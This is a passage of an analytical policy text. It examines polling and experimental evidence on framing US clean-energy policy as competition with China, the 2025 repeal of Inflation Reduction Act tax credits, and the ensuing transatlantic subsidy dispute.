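Erickson and Collins expected competition with China to make climate policy appeal to both American parties, but no Republican in Congress voted for the Inflation Reduction Act. Voters might still respond to the argument even though their representatives ignored it, and if enough did, politicians would eventually have a reason to follow them. Polls that clean energy supporters have run since 2020 suggest that Americans like the argument. Experiments support this less strongly. Some people respond to the argument, others dislike the policies that come with it, and many seem to care more about which party backs a policy.

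### Why polls and experiments give different answers

Most polls on this subject ask people whether they agree with a statement or find a message convincing. People who already support clean energy will agree with almost any argument for it, so a message can be popular without changing anyone's mind. To find out whether a message changes minds, researchers need to compare people who heard it with similar people who didn't.

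An experiment provides that comparison. Suppose researchers randomly divide 1,000 people into two groups of 500. One group reads a plain description of a clean-energy subsidy, and the other reads the same description plus a sentence about beating China. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything except the message. If 60% of the first group and 64% of the second support the subsidy, the estimated effect of the sentence is 4 percentage points. A pollster who gave everyone the second version would have reported 64% support, and readers might credit the message for it even though most of those people would have supported the subsidy anyway.

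Even the 4-point difference might be due to chance. The margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂), where *p* is the share of each group in favour and *n* is its size. Here it is 6 points, so the researchers could not rule out that the sentence had no effect. They would need about 4,000 people to halve the margin, and even more to compare Republicans with Democrats.

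### What Americans tell pollsters

The Asia Society, a New York organisation that promotes ties between the United States and Asia, worked with the progressive polling group Data for Progress on a survey of 1,040 likely voters on 8 and 9 December 2020. The table gives some results from the Asia Society's *Understanding American Voter Attitudes Toward U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* (2021).

| Share who agreed that the United States should | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
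|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on climate change even if other countries do not | 67% | 90% | 53% | 47% |
| Do more on clean energy if China does | 69% | 85% | 60% | 52% |
| Form a partnership with China on climate change | 56% | 71% | 59% | 35% |

The Asia Society concluded that competing with China "drives up support among voters across the political spectrum" for building clean energy. But the survey did not ask any group the same question without the reference to China. The closest comparison is with the statement in the first row of the table, and the overall difference of 2 points is smaller than the poll's margin of error of 3.1 points. Republicans and independents agreed more often with the second statement than with the first, and Democrats less often. This would be expected if rivalry appealed to the right, but the statements also differ in subject, since the first is about climate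 action in general and the second is mostly about producing clean technology.

Many voters evidently saw no conflict between competing with China and working with it. Republicans were the exception. A small majority of them wanted to keep up with China, but only about a third wanted a partnership. Republicans were almost evenly split on a carbon border tax like the one Erickson and Collins had proposed, with 38% in favour and 40% against.

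Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington that campaigns for clean energy and advises Democrats on how to talk about it, has published a series of memos on the subject. The first, *America's Will to Win* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2023), reports a survey of 800 likely voters conducted between 13 and 19 July 2023. In the survey, 72% thought the United States could challenge China's dominance in clean energy and should keep trying, and 81% wanted energy made at home, while only 54% were interested in the climate benefits. The figures suggest which arguments Americans like to hear, but respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster that their country can win.

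The following February, Sagatelova and Becker (2024) claimed in a memo, *How To Talk About Clean Energy and China in 2024*, that voters became more supportive of investing in clean energy when they heard that it would make the country more competitive with China. They did not give the size of the increase or describe a comparison group, and they seem to have relied on the 2023 survey. The memo is more useful as a record of the political argument at the time. Republican politicians were calling clean energy "pro-China" because Chinese companies dominated the market, and Third Way feared that voters would accept the label. Voters who have learned to see solar panels as part of a contest with China may conclude that buying them helps China.

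Third Way's second survey, of 800 registered voters between 1 and 8 May 2025, tested several arguments for building clean energy to compete with China. *Shifting into High Gear* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2025) reports that the most effective arguments were about relying less on fragile supply chains, and that these grouped China with Russia and the Middle East. Messages that China was dominant or "already winning" did worse than messages about domestic benefits. This fits the game with an industrial prize, in which a country that thinks it has lost the industry has no reason to compete for it. Another of the stronger messages called climate change "a global problem" and asked the United States to do its part alongside China and other countries, which is closer to the shared-risk frame than to rivalry.

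The biggest change in the 2025 survey was in support for competing with China, and it came after people read neutral facts about how much the Chinese government spends on clean energy. Sagatelova and Becker think the facts made people feel competitive, but people may also adjust their answers once they see what a survey is about. People can also support competing with China without supporting emissions cuts. Support for making more clean technology at home was already 72%, and according to the memo, its messages were meant more to protect that support from attack than to increase it.

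Attitudes to China had also softened. The share of voters who called it an enemy fell from 36% in 2023 to 29% in 2025, and the share who preferred cooperation to confrontation rose from 32% to 52%. Some of the shift may come from comparing likely voters with registered voters, but that probably doesn't explain all 20 points. Fewer than half favoured tariffs. Even so, most said they would rather see a local factory close than have a Chinese company buy it, while 67% would accept a German buyer. That is a problem for Busby and colleagues' proposal to bring Chinese battery makers to America through joint ventures. In a 2024 survey by the University of Chicago and the polling organisation AP-NORC, *Americans’ attitudes toward electric vehicles, climate, and energy policy*, a majority also said they would choose an American electric car over a Chinese one even if the American one cost $5,000 more,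 though people may feel differently when they have to pay.

### Experiments that mention China

Few experiments have tested whether adding a sentence about beating China changes Americans' support for the same climate policy. In 2023, Gazmararian and colleagues listed international competitiveness as a subject on which public opinion research was still needed. *Green Industrial Policy and Public Opinion*, by the political scientists Mause, Dietz and Dotzauer at the University of Münster, sets out the design of a similar experiment. In it, 9,000 people in France, Germany and the United States read that their government wants to subsidise green industries for one of four reasons: the economy, the climate, technological leadership or geopolitics. The experiment also varies whether the government borrows the money or takes it from other programmes. For now, most of the evidence on messages that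 name China comes from research on related subjects.

In one experiment, researchers tested three arguments about deep-seabed mining, which could supply some of the minerals used in batteries, on 1,142 Americans: that it would spare land from pollution, that it would make the United States less dependent on China, and that it would harm fisheries. Only the argument about China raised support. The same arguments had no detectable effect on 278 professionals at environmental groups, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

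Another team tested messages about the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the United States negotiated with Pacific countries other than China and abandoned in 2017. Support for the agreement rose when people read that it would help counter China, even among committed Republicans, who had started out more hostile to it. Telling people that the agreement would lower prices also raised support. Accurate background information on its own made no difference, which is a reason to be cautious about Third Way's claim that plain facts work best.

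These results show that an argument about China can change what Americans say about a policy. They are weaker evidence about climate policy, which many Americans already associate with one party. Seabed mining was new to most people and had no clear partisan following, so a single argument could more easily change their answers.

China also appears in research on climate treaties, as a possible partner. *Effect of reciprocity on public opinion of international climate treaties* (Stroik, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) surveyed students and other adults in China and the United States. People were less willing for their own country to sign a treaty if they knew that the other would not. American adults were on average more willing if they knew that China would sign, but Chinese respondents did not become more favourable on learning that the United States would. Scimex's *Seeing other countries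 making an effort on climate policy* reports on a survey of 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States. Those who thought the big emitters were making a serious effort were more supportive of climate policy at home, although people who favour such policies may also be more inclined to think well of other countries' efforts.

This makes it harder to interpret a rise in support after people hear how much China is building. Some may want to beat China, while others may be reassured that their own country would not be acting alone. Third Way's neutral facts could have had either effect, as could the second statement in the Asia Society's survey.

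### An experiment in China

Liu and Kuang (2024), in *Climate race or collaboration*, directly compared descriptions of climate politics as competition and as cooperation, but with Chinese readers. In August 2022 they randomly assigned 331 adults to read one of two news articles about the 2021 UN climate conference. The first described a "climate change war" in which China and the United States used the climate as a bargaining chip, and focused on who was winning. The second described the measures the two governments had announced and their plans to work together.

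The article about a race made readers more anxious, by about 1.6 points on a ten-point scale. It also raised nationalist feeling by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to take part in climate activities by 0.16 points on a six-point scale. Each of these two increases was about a fifth of the typical spread in people's answers. Trust in the government's climate decisions did not change measurably. The effect on nationalism was strongest among people who felt they knew little about international affairs and disappeared among those who felt they knew a lot.

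The gain in willingness to act is uncertain. Liu and Kuang calculated it with a statistical model in which the article makes people see climate politics as a contest, which makes them more nationalist and therefore more willing to act. The experiment assigned only the article, so the link between nationalism and willingness to act is a correlation. More nationalist people may simply be keener on public campaigns of any kind. The correlation between how much strategy readers saw in their article and how willing they were to act was only 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

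Everyone read either the article about a race or the one about collaboration, so it is also unclear whether the first increased enthusiasm or the second reduced it. The activities included handing out leaflets and going to information sessions, which are very different from accepting a higher electricity bill. The participants were mostly young, urban and university-educated. The article about a race portrayed both governments as rather cynical, whereas a politician like Biden at the Ford plant presents the race as a patriotic effort. Liu and Kuang's experiment does suggest that framing the issue as a rivalry can stir up nationalism and anxiety, which might outlast any benefit to the climate.

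### Self-reliance, security and jobs

More researchers have tested arguments that politicians use alongside the China argument, such as energy independence and jobs. The results vary with what people understand by security. Gainous and Merry (2022), in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, compared three kinds of security argument and found that the one about dependence on foreign energy had the strongest effect, raising support among Republicans and lowering it among Democrats. *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* tested the argument that the consequences of warming threaten national security. It found no overall effect, and some evidence that such messages led Republicans to consider climate policy less important. Republicans may welcome a reason to produce energy at home but reject another warning about the climate.

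If an argument wins over some Republicans and loses a similar number of Democrats, it doesn't change total support. It could still help where a policy needs votes from both parties in the legislature, provided the Democrats would support the policy anyway.

Clara Brügge of ETH Zurich tested a similar trade-off in Germany in *Opportunity or constraint for viable climate policy* (2026). The study measured 3,407 people's support for green protectionism, which combines subsidies for domestic clean industries with barriers to imports. Some read that the policy would give Germany more control over energy supply chains that depended on too few sources, which for solar panels and batteries largely means China. This information had no effect on overall support. It seemed to raise support only among people who also expected to benefit economically, a pattern Brügge treats as tentative.

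Other participants read that restricting foreign technology might delay progress towards climate goals, which consistently reduced support, especially on the political left. Brügge concludes that green protectionism is unlikely to win new groups over to climate policy and may drive away some existing supporters. The study surveyed Germans, so its results may not hold for Americans, and with more than 3,000 participants it would probably have detected a large effect but could have missed a small one. However, it told participants about a drawback as well as the benefits, which the American polls did not do. Third Way asked voters only about the attractions of making clean energy at home.

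A policy can also look more popular on its own than it does next to alternatives. In two experiments, researchers included tariffs among several policies when they asked Germans to choose between government programmes and Britons to choose between candidates. Both groups consistently preferred other economic policies to tariffs, even when the tariffs would pay for green programmes. The researchers concluded that ordinary polls exaggerate the demand for trade protection.

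Economic arguments without a foreign rival have a somewhat better record, though not among Republicans. In a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *What Drives Public Opinion Towards Federal Legislation Involving Clean Energy Investments?*, Marsalo (2025) randomly assigned 1,212 people in Pennsylvania to read an economic argument for clean-energy investment, an environmental argument or neither. The economic argument did better overall and worked especially well on independents. Democrats responded more to the environmental one, but they were very supportive whatever they read. Neither argument moved Republicans, the group that talk of competing with China is supposed to win over. Marsalo did not test an argument about China, so one might still have moved them.

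### The name on the policy

In real politics, people hear an argument along with the name of the person making it. A survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,760 Americans tested how such names affected support for the Inflation Reduction Act. Everyone read a summary of the law's climate measures. One version added that President Biden had signed the law and that environmental groups, labour advocates and Democratic leaders had led the effort. Republicans and independents who read this version supported the law less, even though the measures were the same. It is unclear which of the names reduced their support.

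The researchers also had some people read a bleak introduction, which warned that climate change might soon outpace people's ability to adapt. Reading it reduced support among independents. The warning did not mention China, but the result is a reason to take seriously Third Way's finding that voters dislike hearing that China has already won.

Other experiments have found similar reactions to political labels. Among 1,203 people in the rural western United States, calling a package of climate and economic measures "the Green New Deal" lowered support by 9.1 percentage points. Even specialists react to labels. In June and July 2024, pollsters asked more than 500 American scholars of international relations about a planned 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars. Good Authority's *What do academics really think about Chinese EV tariffs?* (2024) reports that 39% supported the tariff when it was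 described as President Biden's plan, 28% when it was described as the United States' plan and 22% when it was described as Donald Trump's. Every version was a tariff on Chinese cars, so the 17-point gap between Biden's plan and Trump's came from the politician's name.

Public support for renewable energy fell during the years when American leaders talked most about a race with China. Floodlight's *Support for renewables shrinks as fossil fuel interest grows* reports a Pew Research Center survey in which both Republicans and Democrats were less supportive of renewable energy than five years earlier. A Pew researcher dated the shift to the start of Biden's presidency. The talk of competition did not stop the decline, though support might have fallen further without it.

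### From voters to legislators

Republicans and people who start without a firm view of the policy seem most likely to respond to a message about China or foreign dependence. Objections are most likely to come from people on the left who learn that protection from foreign competition could slow emission cuts. Even where a message works, the experiments usually measure opinion minutes after people read it, often without an opposing argument. In an election campaign, the same voters would also hear opponents call clean energy a gift to China.

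None of these experiments tested members of Congress, who have to consider party leaders, donors and primary elections as well as public opinion. In the December 2020 survey, 52% of Republicans wanted the United States to match China's efforts on clean energy, but their representatives opposed the Inflation Reduction Act, partly for reasons unrelated to climate. Sagatelova and Becker note that clean energy is a low priority for most Americans, which is probably another reason. A legislator can vote against a policy that most constituents favour if few of them will remember the vote at the next election.

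Competition from China can affect how legislators vote even without any messaging about it. Park (2025), in *Is Trade the Enemy of Environment*, compared members of the House of Representatives between 1992 and 2014, a period that includes the surge of Chinese imports into the US. Members whose districts suffered larger import shocks had more pro-environmental voting records. Park's explanation is that imports shrank polluting industries in those districts, which left their representatives freer to support environmental laws. This change in local economic interests would affect votes even if nobody in the district had heard that the country was in a race. However, the study is not an experiment, and these districts may have differed in other ways.

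## The 2025 repeal of US tax credits as a test of the rivalry coalition

On 4 July 2025 President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that ended or shortened many of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy credits less than three years after Congress had created them. Supporters of the credits had argued to Republicans that they would help the country compete with China and that most of the money was going to Republican districts. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress when the act passed, so it shows how much these arguments mattered to them.

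The test is imperfect because the credits were a small part of the act. Its main purpose was to extend the 2017 tax cuts, and cutting the credits helped pay for this. Phenomenal World's *Energy and the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) put the savings at about $50 billion a year, against $350 billion to $400 billion a year for the tax cuts. Members of Congress had to accept or reject the whole package, so a Republican could vote for it and still regret its effect on clean energy. The choice of which credits to keep is therefore better evidence than the final vote.

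### The letters and the votes

In August 2024, Garbarino, Valadao and Chavez-DeRemer (2024) and 15 other House Republicans asked Speaker Mike Johnson not to repeal the whole Inflation Reduction Act. They called the act "deeply flawed", but warned that full repeal would stop projects already under way and leave taxpayers with almost nothing for the billions they had spent. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to Jason Smith, chair of the committee that writes tax law, saying that ending the credits early would raise electricity bills and disrupt investments that companies had planned around a ten-year schedule. Four Senate Republicans, Lisa Murkowski, John Curtis, Thom Tillis and Jerry Moran, made much the same case to their leader in April.

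None of these three letters mentioned China. The signers were the Republicans most willing to defend the credits. They appealed to their own leaders on jobs, electricity prices and certainty for business, and mentioned security only in general terms.

On 1 May, 38 other House Republicans demanded full repeal. Two weeks later, when Smith's committee produced a bill with deep cuts, 14 of the 21 March signatories issued a statement asking for changes. Utility Dive reported that four of the hard-liners, by contrast, blocked the bill in the Budget Committee on a Friday night and let it through on Sunday after winning deeper cuts to the credits.

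The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. According to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*, 13 of the 14 voted for it, and Garbarino, who missed the vote, had intended to. Any one of the 13 could have defeated the bill by voting no. The hard-liners could have done the same, and only they were prepared to.

The Senate was somewhat kinder to wind and solar power, giving developers a year to start construction where the House had given them 60 days. It also dropped a proposed tax on wind and solar projects that relied too heavily on Chinese equipment (Rhodium Group, *Senate Reconciliation Bill Keeps Cuts to Clean Energy*). The bill passed on 1 July when Vice President J.D. Vance broke a 50–50 tie. Of the four senators who had written in April, only Tillis voted no, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) attributes his vote to cuts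 in health care and food assistance.

The House approved the Senate's version on 3 July by 218 to 214. The New Republic's *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters’ Wishes on Clean Energy* (2025) reported that all 21 March signatories voted for it. The magazine asked them why, and only Don Bacon of Nebraska replied. He said he had to judge the bill as a whole and that the country needed permanent income tax rates. Two House Republicans, Thomas Massie and Brian Fitzpatrick, voted no. Massie had signed the letter demanding full repeal. Fitzpatrick had defended the credits, but said his main reason was the bill's changes to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

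Local investment probably influenced who spoke up. Only 10 of the 38 who wanted full repeal had a project linked to the law in their districts. David Joyce of Ohio, who signed the March letter, had not been a prominent supporter of clean energy, but his district included a large battery factory. Investment influenced votes much less. Buddy Carter of Georgia, who also signed the letter, had seven projects and 4,462 expected jobs in his district but voted for the act. Ralph Norman of South Carolina had six projects and 1,933 expected jobs in his district but was one of the four who held out for deeper cuts.

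### What ended and what survived

The final act treated the credits very differently from one another.

| Credit | Under the 2022 law | Under the 2025 act |
|---|---|---|
| New electric cars, bought or leased (30D, 45W) | Available through 2032 | Ended for cars acquired after 30 September 2025 |
| Household solar panels (25D) | Available through 2034 | Ended after 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms (45Y, 48E) | Phase-out after 2032 or later | Construction must start by 4 July 2026, or the project must be running by the end of 2027 |
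| Grid batteries, new nuclear and geothermal plants (45Y, 48E) | Phase-out after 2032 or later | Full credit if construction starts by the end of 2033, none if it starts after 2035 |
| Existing nuclear plants (45U) | Available through 2032 | Same end date |
| Factory output of solar and battery parts (45X) | Shrinks from 2030, ends after 2032 | Same dates |
| Factory output of wind parts (45X) | Shrinks from 2030, ends after 2032 | Ends after 2027 |
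| Critical minerals (45X) | No end date | Shrinks from 2031, ends after 2033 |

The new act dropped the emissions test that could have extended the clean electricity credits past 2032. It also added coal for steelmaking to the list of minerals that earn the factory credit, at 2.5% of production costs.

In terms of the two-country game, Congress cut most of the support that made it cheaper to reduce emissions but kept most of the support for winning a share of the industry. An American factory can still collect a tax credit for each solar panel it makes, but a developer who starts building a solar farm in 2027 and finishes in 2028 gets no tax credit for it.

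### The new foreign-entity rules

The credits that survived came with stricter limits on ties to China. In the 2022 law, the foreign-entity rules applied only to the household credit for new electric cars. The 2025 act added new foreign-entity rules to the credits for clean electricity and factory output. A company cannot claim these credits if it is a "prohibited foreign entity", which includes Chinese companies and any American company in which a single Chinese company owns at least 25%. A licensing deal that gives a Chinese partner effective control over production can also disqualify an American manufacturer. These rules make it harder to arrange the joint ventures and licences that Busby and colleagues had recommended.

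A separate test, called "material assistance", concerns equipment. It applies to power and storage projects that start construction after 2025. The developer calculates what share of the cost of the project's manufactured equipment goes to suppliers that are not prohibited entities:

(total equipment cost − cost of equipment from prohibited entities) ÷ total equipment cost

For a grid battery, the result must be at least 55% if construction starts in 2026. The minimum rises by 5 percentage points a year to 75% after 2029. For power plants, the minimum starts at 40% and rises to 60%.

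Suppose a developer starts building an $80 million grid battery in 2026. The manufactured equipment costs $60 million, including $30 million for cells from a Chinese company. The non-Chinese share of the equipment cost is 50%, below the required 55%, so the developer gets no credit. If it bought $3 million of the cells from an American or South Korean company at the same price, the share would reach 55%, and it could claim 30% of the project's cost, or $24 million. Replacing more of the cells would gain it nothing under this test. For a battery started in 2030, no more than $15 million of the same equipment could come from Chinese companies.

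Some defenders of the credits thought that such rules would help China. In June 2025 Jen Kiggans of Virginia, Fitzpatrick and other House Republicans told Senate leaders that the House version could harm American competitiveness, "particularly against China", by making it too hard to build factories and power plants. They did not object to the principle of restricting Chinese involvement. A bill that Kiggans introduced in May would have phased out the credits and restricted the involvement of China, Russia and Iran (Office of Rep. Jen Kiggans, *Kiggans Fights to Secure America's Energy Future*, 2025). Huq and Hering (2025) reported that the solar and battery industries saw the restrictions as a possible "poison pill", a condition so hard to meet that a credit might remain in law but be of little use. In 2025, as in 2022, rivalry with China had more influence on who could claim the credits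 than on whether Congress provided them.

### Calling the credits a subsidy to China

Opponents of the credits also appealed to rivalry with China. The 38 House Republicans who wanted full repeal complained that China "gladly sells us solar panels" while building more coal plants at home, and warned of "dependence on hostile regimes". But this was a small part of their case, and they wrote mostly about the cost to taxpayers, which they put at $1 trillion over ten years, grid reliability, and their party's promise to end the subsidies.

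Trump gave the argument more prominence in an executive order three days after signing the act. *Ending Market Distorting Subsidies for Unreliable, Foreign-Controlled Energy Sources* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the Treasury to enforce the new deadlines strictly and to stop supporting supply chains "built in, and controlled by, foreign adversaries". *Republicans ask Trump to restrict Chinese solar, grid parts* (Portuondo, 2025) reports that in November 2025 more than 50 House Republicans asked the administration to limit imports of Chinese solar and battery equipment, which they considered a security risk.

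Republicans who agreed that China was a rival could still disagree about what to do. *China's head start on clean energy is shaping the debate*, in which the conservative group C3 Solutions summarises Politico's reporting, describes some Republicans who wanted the credits so that America could out-compete China. Others thought the effort was futile because of China's subsidies, forced labour and theft of technology. They were like the country in the two-country game that thinks it has already lost the industry. The figures Biden used at the Ford plant to show China's lead could support either conclusion.

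### What survival depended on

The credit for new electric cars ended less than three months after Trump signed the act, though it should have been among the safest if competition with China had protected the credits. Congress had designed it to keep Chinese companies out of the supply chain, and Biden talked about the contest over cars and batteries more than any other. Competition with China also doesn't easily explain why Congress cut support for both wind farms and the factories that supply them. American wind farms mostly use turbines from American and European companies, so wind subsidies sent little money to China. The survival of the credit for battery and solar factories does fit, since China dominates both industries, but local jobs could explain it just as well, because many of these factories were in Republican districts.

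Budget pressure explains why the credits were at risk, but it explains less well which ones survived. House Republicans planned to cut more than $500 billion of the credits to help pay for the tax cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Republicans Balk at House Plan to Gut Energy Tax Cuts* (2025). The nuclear power credit was cheap to keep, but the factory credit was among the most expensive, and most of it survived.

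Lobbying helped nuclear power. Representative Dan Newhouse of Washington State led a letter defending it, which about 25 House members signed (Office of Rep. Dan Newhouse, 2025). Energy Secretary Chris Wright also asked Congress to protect it, and Washington Examiner's *Final House GOP megabill accelerates clean energy cuts, with relief for nuclear* links his request to the relief nuclear received in the House bill. In June, Constellation Energy, the country's largest nuclear operator, told a House committee that Trump's plans for new reactors depended on the credits, Axios (2025) reported. But solar companies and electric utilities lobbied too. Ted Fertik, who works on industrial policy at the BlueGreen Alliance, told Phenomenal World that utilities were among the most prominent defenders of the clean electricity credits because they feared a jump in prices.

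The outcome for power plants matched Republican opinions of each technology more closely than the amount of lobbying did. Wright considered wind and solar power bad for the grid because their output depends on the weather, and Trump made the same complaint in his order. Nuclear and geothermal plants run steadily, and batteries can supply power when it is needed. All three kept their credits for about another decade. Many Republicans already wanted what lobbyists for nuclear power were asking for.

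### Visible projects and invisible policy

A member of Congress has little to fear from cutting a subsidy if voters do not know that it paid for a nearby factory. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, tested whether voters knew. The researchers surveyed 5,026 American adults online in 2024 and measured how far each lived from new wind and solar projects and working clean-energy factories. They then compared people in the same state who lived at different distances from these sites, adjusting for party, income and other differences.

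About 27% of Americans said they had seen a new clean-energy project in their community in the past year. The fifth of people living nearest to such projects were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to have noticed one than the fifth living farthest away, but they were no more likely to say Biden was responsible. The survey could have missed a small effect, though the researchers could rule out one larger than about 7 points. Nationally, 49% held their governor responsible and 41% held Biden responsible, according to DeSmith in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*. Even Democrats were slightly more likely to name their governor than Biden.

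To find out why, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley collected public statements about 327 factory projects. Governors had commented on about two-thirds of them and the Biden administration on about half. Companies mostly thanked governors and local officials, and Republican governors never credited Biden. Biden's officials mentioned the 2021 infrastructure law, which some Republicans had supported, more often than the Inflation Reduction Act. In the Heatmap podcast *A New Theory About Why Biden’s Big Climate Law Failed*, Gazmararian said he visited a new battery plant in Weirton, West Virginia, in 2023 and asked a local politician who was responsible for it. The politician laughed and named the governor's pet, Baby Dog, which had its own seat at ribbon-cuttings.

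The survey question asked who had brought clean energy to the respondent's state, which may have favoured governors. Many governors had also earned the recognition by offering companies state tax breaks. A president who claimed more of it could have done harm, given how Republicans and independents reacted to a description that named the law's backers. The three researchers say only that Republican legislators might have felt more pressure to protect the tax credits if voters had known what the law did for them.

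Voters can come to like a subsidised industry without crediting the president who subsidised it. Balkir (2026), in *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*, studied a bonus that raised the credit for wind and solar farms from 30% to 40% of their cost in places with fossil fuel jobs and above-average unemployment. These places ended up with 33% more renewable capacity than places with similar industries whose lower unemployment ruled them out, or 11% more after Balkir allowed for projects that developers had already planned. Support for requiring utilities to use renewable power rose by 5 percentage points more than in the comparison group, and by 10.5 points among people who called themselves "not strong" Republicans.

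This result is more encouraging for people who hope that subsidies will create their own supporters, though the two sets of places differed in unemployment by design and possibly in other ways. Support for regulating carbon emissions did not rise, which matches Møller's finding that clean industries mainly increase support for themselves. The change also came among moderates, who have less influence than committed partisans in Republican primaries. Most of the 38 members who demanded full repeal held seats so safe that they had more to fear from a primary than from a general election.

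### Emissions and investment after the act

Forecasters agree that the act will raise American emissions but disagree about how much. The table gives projections collected in the Roosevelt Institute's *Where America's Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026). The Princeton team runs the REPEAT project, which tracks the effects of federal energy policy.

| Emissions in 2035, compared with 2005 | Before the 2025 act | After the 2025 act |
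|---|---|---|
| Princeton University | −40% to −44% | −25% |
| Rhodium Group | −41% | −32% |
| Energy Innovation | −45% | −41% |

Princeton's "before" figure reflects Biden's policies in general, including regulations as well as tax credits, so the 2025 repeal probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The 9-percentage-point difference in Rhodium's projection is as large as the cut that Bistline and colleagues had expected from the Inflation Reduction Act by 2030.

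Most of the damage from the repeal should come after 2030. Rhodium expects the same additions of clean power capacity until then in its low, middle and high emissions scenarios, partly because projects that met the construction deadline keep their credits. In August 2025 the Treasury made that deadline harder to meet by requiring large wind and solar projects that had not yet started to begin physical work, instead of letting them qualify by spending 5% of their cost in advance. They then had about four years to finish. Lily Bermel, an energy researcher cited by the Roosevelt Institute, compared several models and found that on average 74% of the clean capacity once expected by 2035 would still be built.

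The Treasury issued interim guidance on the material-assistance test in February 2026. The guidance let developers use standard cost shares for each part instead of asking every supplier for its actual costs. This made the test easier to apply but left the minimums unchanged.

Factory investment weakened sooner. In 2023 companies cancelled $11 billion of planned clean-energy projects, equal to 5% of what they announced that year. In 2025 they cancelled $57 billion, equal to 41% of the $139 billion they announced. Of the investment they cancelled after the act passed, 64% was in projects that had lost some or all of their federal support. But the repeal cannot be the only cause. The rest of the cancelled investment was in projects that had lost no support, and cancellations had begun to rise before the act passed. Rhodium Group's *Worlds Apart* also finds that investment in clean-technology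 factories has fallen back in China as well as in the United States.

Construction of power projects held up better. At the start of 2026, developers planned to add a record 86 GW of generating and storage capacity that year, about half of it solar and more than a quarter batteries. Some of this was a rush to beat the deadline, so it is weak evidence of what will happen once the protected projects are finished. Electric car buyers had already gone through such a rush. Electric cars made up about 10% of new car sales in the third quarter of 2025, just before the credit ended, and about 6% in the fourth.

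### How the three views explain the repeal

People who think rivalry speeds up emissions cuts can point to the factory credit. Republicans who did not care about the climate kept paying companies to make solar panels and batteries in America, while tightening the rules against China. But Erickson and Collins had hoped for a climate policy that would survive a change of president, and the act cut short the credits for wind farms, solar farms and electric cars, which were expected to produce most of the emissions cuts.

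Defenders of open trade can argue that the rivalry frame made the credits easier to attack. Once politicians of both parties had described solar power as a contest with China, opponents could present every imported panel as a payment to an adversary. This argument explains the new foreign-entity rules well, but not why Congress cut support for wind power so heavily, or why the members who demanded full repeal spent most of their letter on other complaints. Republicans had opposed the Inflation Reduction Act from the start and would very likely have tried to repeal it even if nobody had mentioned China.

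The view that domestic interests matter most fits the repeal best, but only if it gives party loyalty more weight than local investment. None of the 21 Republicans who signed the March letter rebelled, as they would have if legislators simply protected whatever brings jobs to their districts. Their party's leaders, donors and primary voters cared more about tax cuts, and its president had promised to end the credits. Local interests had more success when they asked for something the party could accept, such as keeping the nuclear credits or giving wind and solar developers another year.

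Those interests persisted after the vote. In April 2026, House Republicans including Fitzpatrick introduced a bill to remove the early deadlines for wind and solar power, according to PV Tech's *Republicans introduce American Energy Dominance Act* (2026). The deadline for starting construction passed in July with no change from Congress.

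## The subsidy contest between the United States and Europe

The Inflation Reduction Act was partly aimed at China, but it also started a dispute between the United States and its allies. Apart from the foreign-entity rules, most of its sourcing rules disadvantaged allies as much as China. A household could not claim the 30D credit for a car assembled in Germany or South Korea, and a solar farm built with Spanish steel could not earn the domestic-content bonus. *The resurgence of US industrial policy and Europe's response* (2025) describes the law's aim as forcing companies to reorganise their supply chains in favour of American clean-technology firms. European, Japanese and South Korean companies were among those that stood to lose.

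### The allies' complaints

European governments had spent years asking the United States to do more about climate change. *In a green subsidy race, the EU should not imitate the US* (2022), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, observes that they could hardly object when it finally did. They objected to the conditions attached to the subsidies. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require a country to treat imported goods like domestic ones once they have cleared customs. *How Europe should answer the US Inflation Reduction Act*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, welcomes the climate law but calls its local-content rules a blow to the trading system that could encourage other countries to adopt similar rules.

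European subsidies for electric cars averaged about €6,000 and did not depend on where the car was made, according to *The Inflation Reduction Act* (Landais, Jean and colleagues, 2023), a joint statement by the French and German governments' councils of economic advisers. But the European Union (EU) charged a 10% duty on imported cars, compared with 2.5% in the United States. The difference is $3,750 on a $50,000 car, half the value of the American credit, so the European market was less open than the EU's complaint implied.

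In October 2022 Washington and Brussels set up a task force to discuss the law, but it could not change the assembly rule, which Congress had written. *The Real Reasons Why Europe Is Concerned by the US Inflation Reduction Act* (Wright, 2022) reports that Biden told the French president, Emmanuel Macron, that he would try to "tweak" the law to stop it discriminating against European companies. The most useful concession was the leasing route, which the Treasury confirmed that December. Landais and colleagues thought that leasing might become the normal way to sell imported electric cars in America, leaving the local-content rules with little practical effect.

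The two sides also tried to negotiate over minerals. Minerals from the EU and Japan did not count towards the 30D credit, because neither had a free trade agreement with the United States. In March 2023 Japan signed a short agreement in which both countries promised not to tax exports of battery minerals to each other, and the Treasury decided that this counted as a free trade agreement. Senior Democrats protested that Congress had never voted on the agreement. The EU began similar talks that month but never concluded them. A deal would have helped European mines and refineries supply batteries for cars assembled in North America, but it would not have helped cars assembled in Europe.

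South Korea's free trade agreement with the United States meant that its minerals qualified, but the agreement did not help its cars. In May 2022 Hyundai promised to build a $5.5 billion electric-car factory in Georgia. Three months later, the new law ended the credit for the cars it was still shipping from Korea, and the South Korean government complained. South Korean battery makers did much better, because they could claim the 45X credit for cells they made in America. In 2024 LG Energy Solution recorded about 1.5 trillion won of these credits, roughly $1 billion, and would have made an operating loss without them.

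### Europe's own subsidies

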